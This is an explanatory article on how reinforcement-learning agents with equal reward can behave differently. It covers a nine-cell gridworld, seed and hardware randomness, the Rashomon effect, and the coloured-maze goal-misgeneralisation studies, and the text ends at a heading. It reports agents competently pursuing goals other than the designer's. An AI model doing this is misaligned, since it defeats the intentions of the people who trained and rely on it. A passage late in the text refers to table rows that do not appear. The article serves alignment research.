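# Why it matters for alignment, interpretability and retraining that equally rewarded agents can behave differently

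## How can two agents earn the same reward and behave differently?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that the designer attaches to outcomes. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, build programs that play games, and turn language models into assistants. Training changes the program in whatever way raises the reward, but the reward often doesn't fully determine how the program behaves. Two programs can collect equal reward on a task and still act differently, either during the task or later, when conditions change. Behavioural multiplicity is the existence of several such programs for one task.

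Two AI systems that earn the same score may still act differently in situations the test left out, and an explanation of one may not hold for the other. Similarly, a model retrained from scratch may match the score of the one it replaces but behave differently.

Some vocabulary first. The learning program is the agent, and the world it acts in is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a board. It takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy names one action per state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

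$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value makes a late reward worth little. The environment or the policy can be random, so a fair comparison between two agents uses their expected return, the average over many episodes. Two agents earn "equal reward" when their expected returns on the training task are equal.

In most current systems, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A run is one complete execution of a training procedure, and it produces one trained model. The procedure makes random choices, starting with the initial weights, and a number called the seed determines these choices. Repeating the procedure with a new seed usually produces a different policy.

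### Nine cells, sixteen best policies

A very small task shows most of what can happen.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C |
| D | E | F |
| G | H | I (goal) |

The agent starts in A and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches I and nothing before that, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The shortest path takes four moves, so the reward is discounted three times and the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. One wasted move reduces the return to 0.656.

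An optimal agent therefore moves only right and down. In C and F only "down" brings it closer to the goal, and in G and H only "right" does. In A, B, D and E both moves bring it equally close. From A, for instance, "right" leads to B and "down" leads to D. Both cells are three moves from the goal and worth 0.81, so either move from A is worth 0.729 after one more step of discounting. Since four cells have two optimal moves each, there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies that are optimal from every cell.

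Those sixteen policies produce only six routes from A, because every route consists of two moves right and two moves down, which can be ordered in six ways. The route along the top and down the right-hand side never enters D or E, so four policies share it, one for each combination of moves in those two cells. Four more share the route down the left-hand side and along the bottom. The other four routes pass through the middle and miss only one cell that offers a choice, so two policies share each of them.

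Three of the sixteen are enough for what follows.

| Policy | Move in A | in B | in D | in E | Route from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-first | right | right | right | right | A, B, C, F, I |
| Down-first | down | down | down | down | A, D, G, H, I |
| Switched | right | right | right | down | A, B, C, F, I |

The right-first and down-first policies choose different first moves, so an observer can tell them apart. The right-first and switched policies differ only in E, which neither enters when starting from A, so watching them from that start can't distinguish them. If both start in E, right-first leaves through F and switched leaves through H. Both are still optimal there, but if a pit were added to H after training, only the switched policy would fall into it.

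Sixteen is also a low count because it includes only policies that are optimal from every cell. If an agent always starts in A, its moves in cells off its route don't affect its reward. For example, a policy that runs along the top row still earns 0.729 even if it would push against the left-hand wall forever when started in D. Each of the six routes fixes the move in four cells and leaves four cells free, with four possible moves in each, so 6 × 4⁴ = 1,536 of the 65,536 deterministic policies earn the maximum from A. Infinitely many stochastic policies also earn it, since an agent can choose at random between tied moves.

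The designer can remove some ties. Discounting already removes ties between short and long routes. Without it, every policy that eventually reaches the goal would earn 1. A bonus of 0.01 for entering B would rule out going down from A, though three routes would still tie.

In practice, the same algorithm can learn policies that behave differently. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows two policies that phased Q-learning produced on the same gridworld. One is more likely to reach the goal on the left, and the other is more likely to reach the goal on the right.

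### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Right-first and down-first behave differently on the task, while right-first and switched differ only off it. Behavioural multiplicity covers both kinds of difference. Watching the agents perform the task is enough to find the first kind, but finding the second requires putting them in states they do not normally reach.

Two agents can also act alike in every state and differ only internally. Suppose one program stores the right-first policy as a list of eight entries, one for each cell short of the goal, and another stores it as the instruction "go right until the wall, then down". Both take the same action in all eight cells, but the reason for going right differs, so this case bears on explanation more than on behaviour.

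Which of the last two cases applies depends on which states we count. On a grid of sixteen cells, the instruction still works but the list has no entry for the new cells, so programs that matched everywhere on the small grid now differ. "The same behaviour everywhere" therefore means the same behaviour in a particular set of states, and nobody has a complete list of the states a system will meet in the open world.

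### Where the differences come from

Several policies can earn the same reward because some behaviors tie in reward and because the agent seldom or never visits some states. Chance determines which of these policies a given training run reaches, through variation in the initial weights, the order of the data, the agent's exploration and the hardware.

A learning agent works with estimated values, so a small error can break a tie between actions. In cell A, the true values of "right" and "down" are both 0.729. If one run estimates them at 0.7291 and 0.7289, the agent goes right. If a second run makes the opposite error, its agent goes down, so an error of one part in several thousand changes the whole route. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that two runs of its algorithm return the same policy when their value estimates are identical in every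 state and a fixed rule breaks any ties.

Reward constrains behavior even less in states the agent has never visited. A neural network produces some action for cell E even if the agent has never been there, and that action is a by-product of what the weights learned elsewhere. Behavior in rarely visited states is almost as unconstrained. If an agent enters some cell in one episode out of 10,000 and always fails from there, its expected return falls from 0.729 to about 0.7289, a difference few evaluations would detect.

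The fullest breakdown of the chance element comes from Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network estimates the value of each action, and listed what varies from run to run:

- the initial weights of the network
- the random batches of past experience on which it trains
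- the random actions that the agent takes in order to explore
- randomness in the environment
- arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU)

They then gave each source of randomness its own seed and switched the GPU to deterministic arithmetic, after which repeated runs produced identical weights. Next they let one source vary at a time, training five networks per condition for 20 million steps on the Atari game Breakout, and found that a single source could substantially change how well the agents scored. Because they measured the spread in scores, the experiment is only indirect evidence about agents that score the same, but it does show that each source alone can change the result of a training run.

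Nagarajan and colleagues also explain that reinforcement learning is more exposed to chance than learning from a fixed dataset because the agent gathers its own data. On the grid, an agent whose first random moves happen to lead along the top row finds its first reward there. Its estimates for B and C rise, so it goes that way more often and leaves D and G almost unexplored. Early luck therefore determines both which of the equally rewarded routes the agent takes and which cells it will know little about.

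Chance differences seem to matter more when they occur early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, perturbed neural networks at different points in training. In an initial "chaotic" phase, extremely small changes reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and the effect shrank quickly as training went on.

Hardware is the least obvious source of these differences. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of lanes and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a fully auditable training run, therefore distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result each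 time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. A program can be deterministic without being reproducible. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program, for example, produced different learning curves on two machines.

Numerical differences in the last decimal place sometimes change the outcome of reinforcement learning on language models. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models disclose their own failures, kept the seed and the total batch of data fixed and changed only how the computer split that batch into smaller pieces. In exact arithmetic, the split would not affect the training step. Repeating one configuration gave bit-for-bit identical results in all five runs, but changing the split could redirect training and lead to large differences in behaviour. The same seed therefore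 guarantees the same run only if the hardware and software also stay the same.

### Measuring how far apart two policies are

The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which two policies choose the same action. Right-first and down-first agree in four of the eight non-goal cells, or 50%. Right-first and switched agree in seven of the eight, or 87.5%, but they agree in 100% of the cells they visit, so the score can depend as much on which states are counted as on the policies.

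For stochastic policies the usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the available actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence between two action distributions, p and q, is zero when they are identical and grows as p puts more weight on actions that q makes unlikely. Suppose that in cell A one agent goes right with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1, while another chooses each with probability 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.37 if the first agent's distribution is p and 0.51 if the second's is. Researchers who want a single figure often use the average, here 0.44, which they call the symmetric KL divergence. KL divergence is of little use for deterministic policies because it is infinite whenever one policy takes an action to which the other gives zero probability.

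Both measures compare two particular policies. To describe a whole training procedure, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the divergence to expect between two independent runs, as the yardstick for a training method that aims to reduce it:

$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(i)},\,\pi^{(j)} \sim \mathcal{A}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[\,D\big(\pi^{(i)}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi^{(j)}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]\Big], \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[d^{\pi}\big]$$

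Here 𝒜 is the training algorithm, π⁽ⁱ⁾ and π⁽ʲ⁾ are the policies from two separate runs of it, and D is any measure of the difference between two action distributions. d^π is how often policy π visits each state, and μ is the average of d^π over the policies that 𝒜 produces. The formula gives the average difference between how two runs would act in the same state, taken over pairs of runs and over the states that such policies tend to visit. Hussing and colleagues train ten runs per method, pool the states that the ten runs visit in evaluation, and average the symmetric KL divergence over every pair of runs.

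In the grid, let D be 1 where two policies choose different moves and 0 where they choose the same one. Suppose a training procedure produces the right-first policy half the time and the down-first policy half the time. Both policies visit cell A, so it gets a quarter of the weight in μ, and the other six cells on the two routes get an eighth each. The policies disagree in cells A, B and D, which together have half the weight. Two independent runs produce different policies half the time, so 𝒱 is ½ × ½ = ¼.

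If the procedure yields right-first or switched, 𝒱 is exactly zero, because the runs differ only in a cell that neither visits. Hussing and colleagues chose the visited states to measure the behaviour that an algorithm actually produces. A low score therefore gives no information about behaviour off the task, which is what much of the worry in AI safety is about. They also warn against using the measure alone. An algorithm that always produced the same useless policy would score zero, so the score is meaningful only alongside the return.

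### From "Rashomon" to underspecification

The idea is older than deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" to mean that many different equations may fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts but give very different accounts of what happened. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from thirty to predict an outcome. Many of these sets may come within 1% of the lowest error but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

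Breiman was concerned with what a scientist may conclude from a model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) asked what a model will do after release. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and the pipeline has no way to select the one its designers would want.

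They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong thing. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. That kind of fault should appear in every model trained on the data, whereas underspecification makes models that differ only in their seed fail in different ways. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, treats underspecification and Breiman's Rashomon effect as one phenomenon, and admits noticing only after the large study that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

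*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, puts two models in the same "Rashomon set" when they differ by no more than a chosen threshold on every measure of performance. The models exhibit multiplicity if they also differ by more than a threshold on something else that matters. These definitions carry over to reinforcement learning with little change, with expected return replacing test error as the performance measure. Two agents show behavioural multiplicity when their expected returns are close enough to put them in the same Rashomon set but their behaviour, measured by action agreement or KL divergence, differs by more than a threshold.

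Researchers use the name "Rashomon" in different senses, though the idea itself is more settled. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses Breiman's broad sense of many different but equally good models. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, apply the word to policies that earn nearly the same return but act differently, for instance in rare states. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, mean almost the reverse, policies that learn from the same data, visit the same states and take the same actions, but differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker consider it well known, and a separate matter, that several optimal policies can follow different strategies.

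Breiman's wording allows both readings, since models with equal error may or may not make the same predictions. But Gross and colleagues test for identical behaviour only in the states that a policy can reach in the original task, and some of their matching policies behaved differently when the task was longer. On the grid, those policies would be like right-first and switched, which behave differently only outside the original task.

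## How differently do agents trained in the same way behave?

Anyone can list the tied policies on a nine-cell grid by hand, but with neural networks, the only way to find out how much agents differ is to repeat the training and compare the results. An ideal experiment would change only the seed, keep the agents whose expected returns match, and compare what they do. Few experiments do all of this, so the evidence that agents behave differently on the training task is better than the evidence that equally rewarded agents do. Outside the training task, an experiment with 100 runs that differ only in their seed gives a clearer answer.

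### Differences on the training task

Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari games with three standard algorithms. For each game and algorithm, they trained ten agents with different seeds and had each finished agent play 100 games. Researchers usually reported an average score, which the experiment shows can hide large differences. On Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 2,425 points but seldom scored near that, because their scores fell into two clusters, one above the average and one below. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the scores of all ten agents were pooled, so some seeds had produced better players than others. In another case, all ten seeds gave much the same spread of scores.

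These differences in score are only indirect evidence about behaviour. If two agents have different spreads of scores in the same game, they must be playing differently. But the Space Invaders agents did not earn equal returns, and agents with the same spread may still play differently. Clary and colleagues also warn that one agent's scores can vary so much from game to game that, with only a few games per agent, seeds can appear to differ when they don't.

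*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of a low-cost robot arm, addresses that problem by testing the same trained models repeatedly. The arm learned from demonstrations instead of reward, but the measurement problem is the same. With one pretrained model, π0.5, the tests detected no difference between seeds. With another, SmolVLA, the seeds differed in whether the arm started moving at all. A third method, Diffusion Policy, was the least repeatable, both between seeds and between repeat tests of a single trained model. So the size of the seed effect depends on the training method, and some of what looks like a seed effect is test noise.

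Comparing actions is more direct than comparing scores, but two recordings of a video game rarely contain exactly the same screen. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, therefore trained a network to sort similar screens into the same discrete state. Their metric compares two players' actions only in states that both players reached. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a test of the metric on seven Atari games, with four algorithms and five seeds per algorithm. The test treats each of the 20 agents as having its own style, and the metric must match recordings to the right agent. In most of the games, it was most accurate with the learned states. Agents that can be recognised by their style do behave differently, but the test doesn't account for their scores, and agents from four algorithms are probably easier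 to tell apart than agents from one.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, come closest to holding the return fixed. They worked on continuous control, in which simulated bodies learn to walk, hop or run. They used three algorithms with 20 seeds each and saved ten checkpoints from every run, which gave 600 policies. For each policy they then measured what one more training step would do to its return. From the same starting weights they took 1,000 separate single steps, each computed from a different batch of data, and ran every resulting policy. This gives a distribution of returns for each policy, with a mean and a measure of fragility called the left-tail probability:

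$$\mathrm{LTP}(Y) = P\big[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\big]$$

Here Y is the return after one update, and mode(Y) is the most common such return. The left-tail probability is the chance that one small change to the weights leaves the agent with less than half of its usual return.

On a simulated four-legged "ant", policies with similar mean returns ranged from steady to fragile, and some failed after roughly one in ten updates. The failures were sudden. A failing policy and a successful one, each a single update away from the same starting policy, typically collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. Policies with similar returns also moved differently. Of two that hopped, one had an upright gait that was very stable but could be slower, while the other had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more prone to failure.

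The returns in this experiment were similar but not equal, and the means are of returns after a further update. Many of the 600 policies are also checkpoints of the same run, so the overall spread mixes differences between seeds with differences between stages of training. However, Rahn and colleagues picked out pairs of policies with similar mean returns but different stability, and some of these pairs came from separate runs of one algorithm. The pairs from separate runs are the closest examples here of equally rewarded agents that differ by chance.

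Rahn and colleagues then blended the weights of two policies in varying proportions. The return hardly dropped when both policies came from the same run, even if more than 100,000 updates separated them, but it often collapsed when they came from different runs. They conjecture that each run specialises in its own family of behaviours, which may be right, but the collapse is weak evidence for it. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's output. Two runs could therefore learn identical behaviour with their neurons in a different order, and a blend of the two could still fail.

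The practical importance of the fragility is also uncertain. A finished policy normally receives no more updates, so its fragility under updates matters only if it also predicts trouble from other disturbances. Rahn and colleagues suggest this link as an intuition. The difference in gait is easier to interpret because it is visible on the task itself, as in the three runs on a simulated cheetah that Hussing and colleagues picture. Agents with similar returns can move in different ways, but nobody has shown how common this is among agents whose returns match closely.

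### A yellow line in a maze

Much of the work on behaviour away from the training task starts from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its designer intended. For example, the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies on its way to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

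In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then placed it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not rewarded colour over shape or shape over colour. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They also report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, which suggests that training determined which behaviour the agents learned, even though the reward did not.

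Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) re-examined the result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and found a flaw in the test. The program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In the larger mazes, this made a line vanish about half the time and a gem about 20% of the time. The agent often could not have chosen the red line because the line was missing from its input.

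They built a simpler version to remove such problems. The maze is always 5 × 5 and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The lines and gems come in pure colours and stay visible in the reduced image. A training run takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents to reach a yellow line. Only the seed differed between runs, which changed the initial weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, which was meant to ensure convergence. The reward is a flat 10 for reaching the line, so all agents that reliably reach it earn the same undiscounted return.

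Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in its training. They measured competence by episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach a goal, and a randomly moving one takes about 96. They measured preference by how often the agent reached one object before the other. Even an agent that pursues only one object would score below 100%, because it sometimes steps on the other along the way. To measure how often this happens, they put an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore count 80% as a full preference.

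Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several had no preference but were just as competent. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the same agents with a green line instead, many preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most remained competent. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

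So how much the seeds agreed depended on the test. An evaluator who used only the red line would have concluded that nearly all the agents generalise the same way.

### The colour-channel explanation

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. The reward is the same whichever it uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the seed largely determines which channel an agent relies on. On a black background, we can easily work out what an agent relying on a single channel would detect.

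| Test | Agent relying on red | Agent relying on green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Detects both objects | Detects only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both objects |
| Red line and green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

An agent that relies on the green channel would go to the gem in the first test because the red line doesn't appear in that channel. In the second test it would detect both objects. The green line would look exactly like the yellow line from training in the green channel, while the gem would have an unfamiliar shape. If the agent goes to the line, shape must have some influence on it even though it relies on the green channel, because an agent that ignored shape would have no reason to favour the line.

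The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, which may be why the red and green tests gave such different results. To check, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds. The red-line and green-line results were then much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

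If this explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because in both tests they fail to detect the red line. A regression across the 100 agents supported this, with one preference accounting for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56). One agent that did not fit this pattern preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned both shape and colour.

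A further experiment fits the explanation less well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the line, and expected the agents to generalise alike. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this. Perhaps the agents differed in how much shape mattered to their choice, or in how they reacted to the green in the yellow line, since no training target had contained green. In either case, the seed affected something other than a choice between two equally good channels.

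Their largest experiment used a white line, which appears in all three colour channels and so gives the agents more ways to learn the task. They trained 512 agents and gave each 11 tests with different pairs of objects. Only one, labelled Agent-439 after its seed, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent, possibly because yellow contains no blue, so an agent relying on the blue channel alone would detect the gem and miss the line.

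With 1,000 mazes per test, the margin of error on one agent's preference is at most about 3 percentage points, so Agent-439's preference is not due to measurement error. How rare such agents are is much less certain. A single case among 512 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found their outliers by searching more than 11,000 measurements, and any large collection will contain some extremes. The result shows that a competent agent with this preference can arise by chance, but "1 in 500" is a very rough estimate of how often that happens.

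### A goal or a quirk of perception?

If an agent relies on the green channel, it is misleading to describe its choice of the gem over the red line as a preference for gems, because the features it uses register only one of the two objects. On this reading, the 100 agents may all have the same goal, something like "go to the object from training", and differ only in how they detect that object.

The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation does not depend on that distinction. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path τ looks more like the work of a policy that pursues some reward R (an "agent") or of a policy that need not pursue anything (a "device", d). They average over the possible rewards and the possible devices, each weighted by a prior probability η:

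$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second. Langosco and colleagues applied this test in a small gridworld. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed. An agent that walks straight to the gem would pass this test, so if the designer had wanted a line, it would count as goal misgeneralisation even if the cause lay entirely in perception.

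The definition classifies behaviour and can't identify which goal, if any, a network represents. Langosco and colleagues found that even parts of the same network can point to different goals. Their CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward will follow. The estimate was highest just before the wall where the coin used to be. When they made the wall permeable, the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right and through the wall in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it. The estimate fits the goal "reach the wall" while the actions fit "go right", so neither goal describes the whole network.

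For the maze agents, "relies on the green channel" is a better description than "prefers gems" because it predicts the results of more tests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that chance gave the agents different desires. Someone who needs the agent to fetch a line gets a gem under either description. The distinction matters more for fixing the problem, because changing the input can sometimes remove a perceptual cause. In runs with grey backgrounds, where lines of every colour appear in all three channels, the difference between the red and green tests disappeared, although many more agents lost competence.

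### When the differences matter

Some agents differ only in how they do the same thing. A user has no reason to care whether an agent on the nine-cell grid goes right first or down first. Differences in gait can matter more. An upright hop and a curved one earn similar returns, but someone building a physical robot would want the one that falls less often.

In the coloured mazes, how much the difference matters depends on what the designer wanted. Agents that take the yellow gem over the green line would disappoint a designer who wanted lines, and the other agents would disappoint one who wanted yellow objects. A designer who never thought about the question has no basis for calling either group wrong. The reward fit all of these intentions equally well, and the seed helped determine which one an agent satisfied.

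Other differences clearly matter. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) covers agents that must reach whichever goal they are given. Runs with the same environment, network and learning rule succeeded in about 26% to 67% of evaluations, depending on the seed. Training performance was only loosely similar across all the runs, but some pairs matched closely. For example, two agents with training success rates of 39% and 40% succeeded in 67% and 43% of evaluations, respectively. The agents differed in competence, with no sign that they pursued different goals. Someone choosing between them by their training record would have had no reason to pick the better one.

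### How much the training data can settle

The training data in the colour-versus-shape experiment contained no information about which goal was intended. Later work has examined training data that contain a little. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue a substitute goal there at the expense of the true one. For example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. A level can separate "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" only if the cheese is elsewhere, and most such levels do.

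Training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not prevent an agent from learning the substitute if those levels are rare. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute goal, in this case reaching the corner, loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The corner-seeking policy is then an acceptable result whenever α ≤ ε. If α = 0.01, for example, that policy loses at most 0.01 in average return.

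In experiments, training often produced the kind of agent that the proof shows is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 in three maze environments, with several seeds per setting. In two of the environments, standard training produced misgeneralising agents until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved generalisation.

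Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, which is the gap between the agent's return on a level and the best possible return there. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so these methods select those levels more often. The strongest version led to the intended behaviour in all three environments at every non-zero α tested. However, it calculated the best possible return on each level exactly, which is rarely possible in practice. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than standard training in the most complex environment.

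These results show that chance has a limited role, since enough informative data can lead the agents to the intended goal. They tell us less about differences between seeds, because the main results are averages over seeds. An intermediate average near the threshold could mean that every agent had partly learned the intended goal, or that some had learned it fully and others not at all.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give more reason to think that behaviour off the task is orderly. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly coherent. They can be modelled by giving each object a single score, so that the chance of choosing one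 object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. When fitted to three quarters of the pairs, this model predicts the favoured object in about 90% of the rest.

The agents' preferences could also be predicted from their training history. A single 57-parameter model, shared by all the agents, used only the list of goals in each agent's training and correctly predicted the favoured object about 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 77% when the model used only the last goal. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. The two studies used different networks and objects, so there may be no general rule about which feature has more influence.

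Brown and Young trained only one agent per training history, so they couldn't measure the effect of the seed directly, but their results put a rough limit on it. A model based on training history alone predicted the agents' preferences correctly 88% of the time, which would have been impossible if the seed had often reversed them. But that figure leaves out pairs between which an agent was nearly indifferent, and chance may affect those choices most. Their red and blue goals also used one colour channel each, so the training didn't contain the tie between channels that yellow creates. The two studies are compatible if training history determines most preferences and the seed matters most where features are about equally useful. However, the split among the agents trained on a red line shows that the seed can matter in other cases too.

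### From mazes to larger systems

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with the same architecture, task and reward can generalise differently in a toy maze. Their result doesn't show how often this happens in a system trained on a wide range of tasks. They note that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn any meaningful generalisation, and that more complex vision-based agents might show real preferences between colour and shape.

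Evidence from richer environments suggests that a high training score can hide a reliance on shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests on 32 modified versions of 17 Atari games, using agents that had trained for 200 million frames. The modifications included simplifications of the original tasks, but the agents' scores still fell on most of them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar failure in which every model trained on the same data learns the same shortcut, and the Atari results are closer to that failure. Because the results are pooled over three seeds, they give little evidence about whether some agents avoided the shortcuts.

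Most studies train only a few agents because training is expensive, and a few agents can reveal only large differences. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports reinforcement-learning runs in which the differences among three seeds were larger than the difference between two reward objectives. For one objective, the measured effect changed sign between seeds. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If one agent in 512 behaves like Agent-439, a study with ten seeds has about a 2% chance of including one, and an even chance would take about 355 runs.

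This is harmless if the goal is only to predict behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable for that purpose. They stop being interchangeable when somebody changes only the planning or only the reward. Suppose engineers improve an agent's planning and leave its reward alone. The agent in the first row would still go to I, while the agent in the second row would now avoid it. Likewise, a machine meant to help people by maximising the reward it infers from their behaviour would do great harm if it inferred the reverse of what they want.

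Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot be learned from observation. People routinely judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some such assumptions.

A fairly weak assumption about how an agent chooses may be enough to infer what it wants from its actions. Skalse and Abate studied algorithms that assume Boltzmann rationality, and asked how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward has the wrong optimal policies. They found that it can be quite wrong, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This condition excludes the agent that plans as badly as possible, and also anyone who habitually chooses the worse option, as people do when a bias is strong.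 By contrast, an algorithm that assumes the agent always chooses perfectly tolerates no error in that assumption.

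## Can reward and actions show what an agent wants or believes?

In the coloured mazes, agents earned equal reward for reaching a yellow line, but this didn't determine what each would pursue when the line was gone. Recording what an agent does in every state, if possible, gives more information about its goal than its score alone. Even a complete record of actions, however, is consistent with many goals.

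Neither a high reward nor a full record of actions is enough to infer an agent's goal, but the reasons differ. A return is a single number, so it leaves out most of what the agent does. On the nine-cell grid, we would expect a return of 0.729 from an agent that seeks the reward in cell I, one that seeks the bottom-right corner whatever is there, or one that favours moves to the right and down. The designer could begin to tell these agents apart by moving the reward to another cell and watching what they do. A full record of actions leaves no further behaviour to watch in that environment, but actions also depend on the agent's beliefs about the world and its way of choosing. An agent with a different goal can take exactly the same actions if its beliefs or way of choosing also differ.

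### Many rewards fit one policy

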